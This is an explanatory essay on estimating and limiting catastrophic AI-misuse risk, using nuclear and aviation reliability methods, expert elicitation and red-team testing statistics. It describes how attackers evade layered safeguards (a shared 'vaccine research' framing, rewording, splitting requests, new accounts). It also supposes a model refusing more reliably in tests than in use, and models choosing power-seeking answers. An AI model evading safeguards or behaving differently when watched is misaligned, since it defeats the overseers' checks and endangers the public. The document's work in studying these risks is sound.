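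The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, set its safety goals in 1986 by comparing reactors with other dangers. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. If other accidents kill about 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first goal limits the risk from reactor accidents to 1 in 2 million per year. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. The goals were policy, not regulation, but they influenced later regulatory decisions.

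All these limits rest on judgements about what people will accept. HSE describes its own boundaries as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation. An AI developer could not determine by testing whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough.

### What AI rules and developers specify

AI developers in Europe do not have to meet a comparable number. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers of general-purpose AI to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, though they may do so in words such as "unlikely" and "high". They must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They then add a safety margin, for example in case tests have underestimated the model or users get round its safeguards. They may proceed only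 if they judge the risks acceptable.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must do so in advance, so they cannot relax it just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks between releases if they record what changed and why. Following the Code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

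Capability tiers are easier to test than probabilities of harm, but they measure ability rather than risk. Two models may be equally able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but if only vetted laboratories can use one of them, that one poses less risk. A developer that uses tiers still has to explain how much risk remains once a model reaches a given tier.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both this law and the EU Code. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not the probability at which a risk becomes "material". OpenAI also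 says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but its passages on accepting risk do not quantify those levels.

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, checked the frameworks of twelve developers and found none that expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. A few did quantify severity. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework referred to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The study covers written commitments, so a company could still be using a numerical limit in private. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published judgements about the risk of particular models, but these are not limits set beforehand.

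In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise five developers for not putting a number on the risk they accept. They want companies to publish numbers, even guesses, so that others can challenge them. A board might mistake a guess for a measurement. But a developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, and leaving out the number makes that level harder to dispute.

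### When nobody knows the probability

A limit is of little use if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to tell whether it falls below that limit. One response is to use expected value, which multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths, the same as a 1 in 10 chance of one death. This lets a board weigh the risk against benefits such as lives the model might save through medical research.

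A reviewer who doesn't know the probability of harm can average over her uncertainty. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is one in ten million and a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000, her average is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. If she gives the higher figure a 1% chance instead, the average falls to about 1 in 100,000. This choice can decide whether the system passes, and without a track record she may have no good reason to prefer one weight to the other.

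The alternative is precaution, which means acting against a serious danger before knowing how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the strong form of this idea. He argues that if regulators must block anything that might cause harm, they can neither allow nor forbid a new medicine, because patients may die either way. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he accepts a narrower version. When the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a reliable probability, it can make sense to take special measures. Regulators should still consider the cost of those measures and whether they create dangers of their own.

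Courts have sometimes gone further. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, cites a 1946 American case about coal mining that threatened to make the ground sink under a railway. The appeal court said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also have closed the railway, because running trains puts lives at some risk. Johnson worries that ordinary cost-benefit analysis depends on experts, and in new areas of science the only experts may be connected to the project they are judging. AI developers are in a similar position when they estimate the risk of their own models.

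In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) asks the earlier question of when a warning deserves attention at all. He argues that the greater the possible harm, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers there put the risk nearer 1 in 100. A delay was justified even without proof that the seals would fail, because waiting for warmer weather would have done far less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew.

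Price is more convincing about which warnings to investigate than about how much risk to accept. He suggests aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound for AI that threatens the whole species. But he doesn't say what would correspond to a flight. Aviation still has about three serious accidents a year at that rate, so how strict the AI limit is depends on whether it applies to a year, a model or a single use.

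### Would tiny probabilities forbid everything?

If a terrible enough outcome makes even a tiny probability matter, anyone could stop any project by describing a bad enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price accepts it as a reasonable objection and replies that decision-makers must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He adds that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

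His second reply is no help to a developer whose risk really may be tiny, and experts can disagree. A better answer is that investigating a warning sacrifices much less than abandoning a project. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster may justify a few days of an engineer's time even when it is too small to justify cancelling the project.

Reviewers can also ask how the disaster would happen. If someone warns that painting a bridge green will kill a billion people but can't explain how, reviewers have just as much reason to fear painting it red, so the warning doesn't help them choose a colour. By contrast, a biologist who describes how a model could help someone past a particular laboratory obstacle has given reviewers a mechanism they can check.

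Acceptance criteria are also set well above zero. Even the line in the withdrawn HSE guidance allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 or more people. Suppose a credible expert tells the invented developer about a route to catastrophe that it had missed, and estimates its probability at 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a tenth of the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000, so the developer must investigate the route and add its risk to the total. It can still release the model if the total stays below the limit.

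## Breaking the catastrophe into steps and estimating each one

Nobody can look up the chance that a new AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, and few people could give a sensible estimate in one go. They may do better with narrower questions, such as how many people will seriously try to misuse the model, or how often a safeguard will let a dangerous request through. A risk model sets out the steps from cause to harm and gives each one a probability or a range. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that both parts are necessary, because numbers give an incomplete picture of the risk if the steps haven't been worked out, and the steps alone don't help anyone weigh a risk against a benefit.

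### Working forwards from a cause

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. The AI developer from the previous section has to show that its yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. Suppose it expects two serious attempts a year to use its model to make a biological weapon.

The developer relies on three safeguards. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A separate program, called a classifier, scans the model's answers and blocks suspicious ones. Staff monitor accounts and suspend users who seem to be working on a weapon. The developer estimates that each safeguard fails 10% of the time. It puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% if all three fail, because the attackers still have to make the weapon and use it before the police find them.

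| What happens to an attempt | Chance per attempt | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 90% | 1.8 |
| The classifier blocks the answer | 9% | 0.18 |
| Staff suspend the account in time | 0.9% | 0.018 |
| All three safeguards fail, but no catastrophe follows | 0.099% | 0.00198 |
| Catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.00002 |

The bottom row comes to 2 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the limit. The developer got this figure by multiplying 10% by itself three times, which is correct only if the safeguards are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of another more likely.

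### Working backwards from the harm

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm and works backward, asking at each step what must have happened just before. The branches meet at two kinds of junction. At an "and" junction, every event below has to happen. For example, if water can reach a reactor through either of two pipes, the flow stops only when both pipes are blocked. At an "or" junction, any one of the events below is enough. If a single pump feeds both pipes, the flow stops when both are blocked or when the pump fails.

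Working backwards can reveal routes that an event tree misses. The developer's event tree began with a customer's request, so every path in it ran through the three safeguards. A fault tree begins with dangerous help reaching an attacker, and the developer has to ask how else that could happen. Perhaps engineers left the model online on a test server with no classifier or monitoring, or an employee has access to an early version that doesn't refuse anything.

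The analyst multiplies the probabilities at an "and" junction if the events are independent, and adds them at an "or" junction, which is approximately correct when they are small. On the developer's figures, all three safeguards fail on 1 attempt in 1,000. If attackers also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a forgotten server, the total risk would roughly double, and better safeguards would not reduce the added risk.

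### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Both kinds of tree work best when a part either works or fails, but in some accidents every part does what its designers specified. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander, probably because sensors registered a jolt when the landing legs unfolded and the software treated it as touchdown, shutting off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find problems like this before they happen. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every action a controller can take, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might make one of these errors, for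 example because its information is out of date.

Suppose the AI developer's customers complain that the classifier keeps blocking harmless biology questions, and staff respond by making it less strict. Staff hear about false alarms but not about successful attacks, so they have many reasons to loosen the classifier and few to tighten it. After a year of small, reasonable adjustments, it may fail far more than 10% of the time, even though nobody has made an obvious mistake. STPA produces no probabilities, so the developer would still have to add this path to its trees and estimate its probability there.

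### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the American nuclear authorities attempted the first full estimate of this kind for a power reactor, one of their advisers, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had given wildly inconsistent results, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The work went ahead in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen of MIT, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

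The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, assessed the risk of a core melt when American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without one. The study used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents. It then used fault trees, with data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error, to estimate how often the systems involved would fail. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

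In 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists with a range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that a factor of five understated the uncertainty. There was too little data for many of the parts, and the study's team had examined only two reactors in detail, then extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Interviewed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were.

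The industry thought the review was too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* calculated that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so it agreed with Lewis on the main point.

Later experience gives a rough check on Rasmussen's estimate. Worldwide, reactors have lost about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, which is at the top of his range, though that figure includes a Soviet design he never studied and counts Fukushima three times. Still, it gives little support to the idea that he was far too pessimistic.

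### Why nobody can finish the list

Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every accident that mattered, but argued that its search was systematic enough to make a serious omission unlikely. In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several systems that were supposed to back each other up. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only water came from a small pump meant for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time. Lewis and colleagues noted that nobody reading the study would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

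They also explained why more effort would not have closed the gap completely. A real reactor has perhaps billions of possible sequences of events, so analysts must leave nearly all of them out. They can try to show that the omitted sequences add little to the total.

The reviewers disagreed about whether Rasmussen's team had done that. Some pointed out that reactors had already run for several hundred reactor-years, so if the study had missed a dominant kind of accident, milder versions of it should have started to appear. Only Browns Ferry looked like a candidate. They concluded that missing paths might multiply the risk by a small number but not by ten. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about the combined risk of known and unknown accidents in such a complex system.

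A developer releasing a new kind of AI model can't use the argument about milder accidents, because the model has no operating history in which they could have appeared. The developer's list may also omit scenarios that a more careful search would have found. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and says that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

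Companies also tend to list the risks they know how to measure. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compared safety documents from four developers and found that measurability was one of the factors that determined which risks stayed in them. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its main framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit a framework about specified severe harms. In May 2026 it included a similar category, harmful manipulation, in a framework written to meet new legal requirements. A reviewer who saw only the 2025 list would not have known that the company had once rated persuasion as seriously as cyberattacks.

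The developer can reduce the problem by having two teams build their trees separately and then comparing the trees, and by asking people who would make good attackers to look for ways around the safeguards. It should also publish the routes it considered and dismissed, so that outsiders can spot any it missed.

### Safeguards that fail together

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once, as the fire at Browns Ferry did. It can matter more than everything else in the model, and it is very hard to estimate.

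Rasmussen's team had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the reactor core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in every hundred affected all the rods, all three would fail once in a million. The team had no good way of choosing between these figures, so it took their geometric mean, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in 2 million, which is 500 times higher.

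They preferred an estimate based on operating experience. A test at a German reactor of American design had found that the whole shutdown system wasn't working. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years of operation, the NRC's staff had calculated a rate of shutdown failure. It implied a chance of about 6 in 100,000 that the system would fail each time a reactor needed to shut down, four or five times the study's figure.

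The AI developer has the same problem. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also defeats the other two. For example, an attacker might present the whole project as vaccine research. The model would then answer the questions, the classifier would not flag the answers, and staff would think the account belonged to a real laboratory.

Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but now 1% of attempts get past all three together. The remaining failures, 9% for each safeguard, coincide by chance on only about 0.07% of attempts. In total about 1.07% get through, ten times more than before:

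2 attempts × 1.07% × 1% ≈ 2 in 10,000 a year

That is twice the limit, so the claim fails, even though no safeguard has become less reliable.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk. If all four were independent, the risk would fall to 2 in a million, but with the shared weakness it stays at about 2 in 10,000. To meet its limit with the existing three, the developer would have to show that no more than about 4% of their failures are shared. It could collect attacks that beat one safeguard and try each on the other two. Waiting for real failures would take too long, because on these figures an attempt gets past all three safeguards only about once in 47 years.

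According to Touzet and colleagues, published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. A reviewer who sees small probabilities multiplied together should ask what could make them all wrong at once.

### Getting numbers from experts

The developer can measure how often its classifier misses a test question, but not how many people will try to build a weapon next year or how many would succeed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models of AI risk must rely heavily on expert judgement for steps like these, and points out that the NRC also uses expert judgement for reactors.

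Lewis and colleagues defended judgement as necessary and compared it to betting on horse races. The odds are only opinions, but over many races they match the results remarkably well. Opinions deserve less trust when nobody has relevant experience, as in the reactor study with the bursting of the main steel vessel that holds the core. The AI developer's model has a similar problem in its final step, from dangerous help to mass death.

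Structured elicitation is meant to get better estimates from experts and to record where their numbers came from. The organiser defines each question precisely and asks for a range as well as a best guess. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, see the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. Answering privately makes it harder for a senior or very confident person to set the figure for everyone.

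The mathematician Roger Cooke added a way to weight the experts' answers. The experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and their results determine how much weight each of them gets. Suppose two biologists each answer 20 questions about past laboratory work. For each quantity, they give a middle figure and a range that should contain the truth nine times out of ten. The first biologist's ranges miss the truth twice, as expected, while the second's miss it ten times, five too high and five too low. By Cooke's calculation, a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries, so the second biologist gets almost no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

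Cooke's weights have usually done better than a plain average on other questions with known answers. It is less clear that they help estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A biologist may know how often laboratories fail to grow a virus and still be a poor judge of what a terrorist group would do.

Informed people can disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 existential-risk tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events, exchanged arguments for months. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

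When the institute checked the questions that had come due by 2025, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, so the superforecasters' earlier records are little reason to favor their estimates. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

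An eightfold disagreement about a single step would raise the hypothetical developer's original estimate of 2 in 100,000 above its limit. If its experts differ this much, the developer should report the result for each group, because an average would hide that the claim passes under one group's estimate and fails under the other's.

### Carrying the ranges through

The developer's single figures also don't show how unsure its experts are. Suppose their 90% confidence ranges extend a factor of three either side of two attempts a year, a factor of five either side of the 1.07% chance that all three safeguards fail, and a factor of ten either side of the 1% chance that a catastrophe then follows.

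A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value from each range, multiplies the three, and repeats this many thousands of times. Log-normal curves are symmetrical on a scale of multiples, and Rasmussen's team used them for nearly everything. If the developer uses them too, the median result is still about 2 in 10,000, but 90% of the results lie between about 1 in 100,000 and 4 in 1,000. About a third are below the limit.

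The average result is about 1 in 900, five times the middle result, or median, because a few very high results pull it up. Whoever writes a safety case therefore needs to say which figure they are quoting. Rasmussen's team quoted medians, and Lewis and colleagues found that some readers mistook them for averages and so underestimated the predicted risk.

The simulation also assumes that the three errors are unrelated. If the model is more capable than the developer realised, it may attract more attackers, get past more safeguards and give better help. With all three values at the top of their ranges, the risk would be 150 times the middle result, or about 3% a year.

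### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI has built one of the most detailed public models of AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine scenarios, chosen with the help of four cybersecurity experts. For each scenario, the team estimated the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step, and the damage a successful attack causes. The team first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to set these values for attackers who make no real use of AI. It then estimated how AI would change the values, linked them in a network of probabilities, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation.

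Nine experts took part in a Delphi study of AI's effect on one scenario, in which a skilled criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. They estimated, for example, how likely the group would be to complete a certain step using a model that could solve security puzzles up to a certain difficulty. The study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other scenarios, the researchers used estimates from language models, which one expert checked for implausible values. Where the researchers could compare the two, the models' probabilities were similar to the experts', but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were more conservative.

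In the ransomware scenario, the expected damage rose with the AI's ability, and so did the uncertainty. The hardest steps for the attackers also changed. Without AI, they were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at moving between machines, but with the best AI agents of late 2025, the reverse was true. A company could use that finding to decide what to defend first, even if it didn't trust the estimate of total damage.

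SaferAI has not yet checked these models against real incidents. The models treat their inputs as independent and assume that defenders don't improve as AI does. Ransomware attacks on small companies are common enough that a check could be done. The invented developer's safety case would need a model of a biological catastrophe, which would have no such incidents to check against.

It might be better to skip the steps and ask experts for the total. They could then allow for things a fixed model leaves out, such as more criminals joining in once attacks become profitable. Experts can also agree on every narrow question but disagree about how the steps fit together, and that disagreement won't show up if they all use the organiser's model. But two experts who give a total may be imagining quite different attacks without anyone knowing. An organiser with enough time should ask for both. If the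 answers are far apart, either the model or the experts' totals leave something out.

### Multiplied guesses and false precision

Critics of these models object that multiplying guesses makes the result look more precise than it is. The result is also easy to influence. The developer's original estimate had five inputs: the number of attempts, a failure rate for each of the three safeguards, and the chance of catastrophe if all three fail. Lowering each input by 30%, a change that few reviewers could prove unreasonable, would reduce the result by more than 80%.

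Lewis and colleagues took this problem seriously but still supported the method. Where data were thin, they wanted analysts to give upper and lower bounds instead of a single number. Where even bounds were impossible, they thought analysts could still use the trees to map out possible accidents and should say plainly what they didn't know.

The reactor study's comparisons between accidents were more useful than its estimate of the total risk. It traced the largest share of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a check valve problem, which the affected plants had dealt with by 1978. It also found that small leaks and human errors contributed a great deal to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not adjusted its priorities to match. Six months later, a small leak and a series of human errors led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

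The hypothetical developer can use its model in the same way to find which guess matters most. In the simulation, the final result is uncertain by a factor of about 20 either way. Knowing exactly how many attempts to expect would reduce that factor only to about 17. If the developer instead narrowed its uncertainty about the chance of a catastrophe after the safeguards fail, from a factor of ten to a factor of three, the overall factor would fall to about nine. Research on how far attackers get once they have dangerous help is therefore more useful than a better forecast of how many will try.

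This defence covers only what is in the model. Rasmussen's team could not have learned from its trees that fire deserved more attention, because the trees barely included it. The invented developer's first model left out shared failures, so testing its inputs could not have revealed that they mattered. Once the developer adds them, its claim passes if they make up 3% of each safeguard's failures and fails if they make up 5%.

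## What tests without a failure can and cannot show

The invented developer's claim depends on how often its three safeguards fail together, which can't be settled by argument alone. To test it, the developer can hire people to pose as customers who want a biological weapon and count how many get past all three safeguards. If nobody does, the developer has learned something, but less than most people would assume.

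### The rule of three

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time will pass 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. It will pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time.

To get a general rule, the tester asks which failure rate would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

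(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this bound, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

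The rule requires the tests to be independent and representative. Representative tests contain the same situations, in the same proportions, as real use.

### Three billion hours

For airliners, the rule of three requires an impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But to show that a system meets the requirement, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

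In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a standard of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers testing a single system that just met this standard would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

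One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment. Depending on the program, engineers would have to remove 9 to 58 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli considered the case where the true rate is one in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal any joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system over 300 times more reliable than it was. John Knight and Nancy Leveson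 ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an engineer who starts with no idea how reliable a system is. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the engineer should give even odds that the system will run for another 1,000 without one. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. They found that other evidence helps only a little. For example, if a company has built ten systems that all met such a standard, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that its eleventh will also meet it is 11 in 12.

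They accepted that extremely reliable systems exist. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers learned this from years of use. Without such a record, one option is to design the wider system so that nobody has to rely on a claim of extreme reliability. British nuclear guidance at the time did this by never crediting safety-critical software with a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands. Aviation authorities instead asked software makers to follow good engineering practice and set no numerical requirement for software errors.

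### Three thousand simulated attacks

Butler and Finelli noted one exception, for systems that receive very few inputs. The testing time needed depends on how many inputs a system has to handle correctly. A flight-control program might take ten inputs a second. If a program took only one a day, and each test lasted a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing would fall from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. They set this exception aside because flight-control programs receive inputs far more often.

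The AI developer is more fortunate, because it expects only two serious attempts a year and can simulate thousands. With a 1% chance of catastrophe once an attempt gets past all three safeguards, it stays under its limit if the combined safeguards fail on fewer than 0.5% of attempts:

2 attempts × 0.5% × 1% = 1 in 10,000 a year

About 600 tests without a failure would be enough to meet the limit, by the rule of three. The developer has run 3,000, equivalent to 1,500 years of expected attacks, and none got through. The upper bound on the combined failure rate is therefore 0.1%, which puts the yearly risk at 2 in 100,000 at most, a fifth of the limit.

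If the tests are representative, they are also strong evidence against the earlier concern that a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared. If they were, 1.07% of attempts would have got through, or about 32 of the 3,000.

A careful reviewer might find the result suspiciously good. Even if the safeguards were fully independent and each failed 10% of the time, as the developer first assumed, about three attacks should have succeeded, and there was only a 5% chance that none would. The safeguards may be better than the developer thought, or the people it hired may be less skilled at attacking them than real attackers.

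The reviewer should also ask how many times the developer restarted testing. A system that fails on 0.5% of attempts has a 5% chance of passing 600 tests. If the developer responds to each failure with a patch that leaves the failure rate unchanged and then begins a new run, the chance of a clean run within ten tries is 40%. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, so testing has to start afresh after each fix.

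The developer has little reason to hide a few failures. With eight successful attacks in 3,000, its upper bound would still be just under 0.5%. But it would have to make sure real attackers couldn't copy those eight.

### A bound in place of a probability

The tests found no failures, which would have been unlikely if the safeguards failed on more than 0.1% of attempts. The developer can't conclude from this alone that there is a 95% chance the failure rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what was known before the tests.

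Suppose a reviewer knows that similar sets of safeguards come in two kinds, bad ones that fail on 0.5% of attempts and good ones that fail on 0.05%. A bad set has about a 5% chance of passing 600 tests, and a good set about a 74% chance. A set that passes still has a 38% chance of being bad if nine sets in ten are bad, but under 1% if only one in ten is, even though the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5% in both cases.

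For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian methods, which start from a stated prior belief and update it as evidence arrives. They added that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior belief is very strong. So using the bound is defensible when nobody has strong prior beliefs about the system, as long as the developer says it has used it.

The figure of 2 in 100,000 is also weak because it combines a cautious value for the safeguards with the developer's best guesses for the other two steps. In the previous section, its experts' ranges went up to six attempts a year and a 10% chance of catastrophe after the safeguards fail. With those values, the yearly risk is 6 in 10,000, six times the limit. Further testing of the safeguards would not show which values are right for those two steps.

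### When the tests differ from the attacks

Three thousand tests may amount to far fewer if they resemble each other. Suppose the developer's testers used only 30 basic approaches and reworded each one a hundred times. If a safeguard that blocks one version nearly always blocks the rest, the 3,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 30. The upper bound is then about 10%, and the yearly risk could be 20 times the limit.

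The tests may also miss methods that real attackers use. If one such method accounts for a tenth of attempts and works half the time, 5% of attempts will get through, however many tests the developer has run without a failure. A missed method that always worked would break the limit if attackers used it in just 1 attempt in 200.

Attackers also learn, which makes the right mix of tests hard to define. Someone whose request is refused can reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts, or open a new account. A fair test has to allow weeks of this and count the whole campaign as one attempt. Even then, it measures only how well the safeguards resist methods known at the time. If someone publishes a new method that works, the failure rate could jump from almost zero to almost 100% overnight. Some methods will appear only in real use, so a test without failures supports releasing a system gradually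 rather than all at once.

Sometimes a system behaves differently under test. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model could do something similar without being programmed to, because training may teach it to respond to cues that a conversation is artificial. It might then refuse harmful requests more reliably in tests than in use. More tests with the same cues wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer could instead build tests from real conversations and check whether the model responds to them differently than to the artificial ones.

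The unit matters for tests as it does for risk limits. If each of the 3,000 tests had been a single prompt, the 0.1% bound would apply to each prompt, and an attacker who sent 1,000 varied prompts could have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the bound applied to each conversation, it would allow up to a million failures a year across a billion conversations.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

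No developer can test a billion conversations before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, propose a way to learn more from a small test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 99 times and a dangerous answer the hundredth. The researchers estimate how often each prompt would produce a dangerous answer if sent repeatedly. These estimates can distinguish a prompt that does so once in 3,000 tries, which would almost certainly look safe in an ordinary test, from one that does so once in a billion.

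They then look at the most successful prompts in the sample. The more prompts a tester tries, the higher the success rate of the best one generally is. The method assumes that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the best prompt's success rate shrinks by a constant factor. In the invented figures below, the logarithm halves each time.

| Prompts tried | Success rate of the best prompt | Source |
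|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 100 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 55 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The researchers fit the curve to the ten highest success rates in the sample. They justify its shape with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

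To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the success rate of the best prompt among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. But some forecasts were badly wrong, so the average error across all settings, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

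Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers let the model answer freely and searched its answers for a key word. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also had some success forecasting whether unusual instructions would lead a model to choose answers that increased its power, though only on multiple-choice questions.

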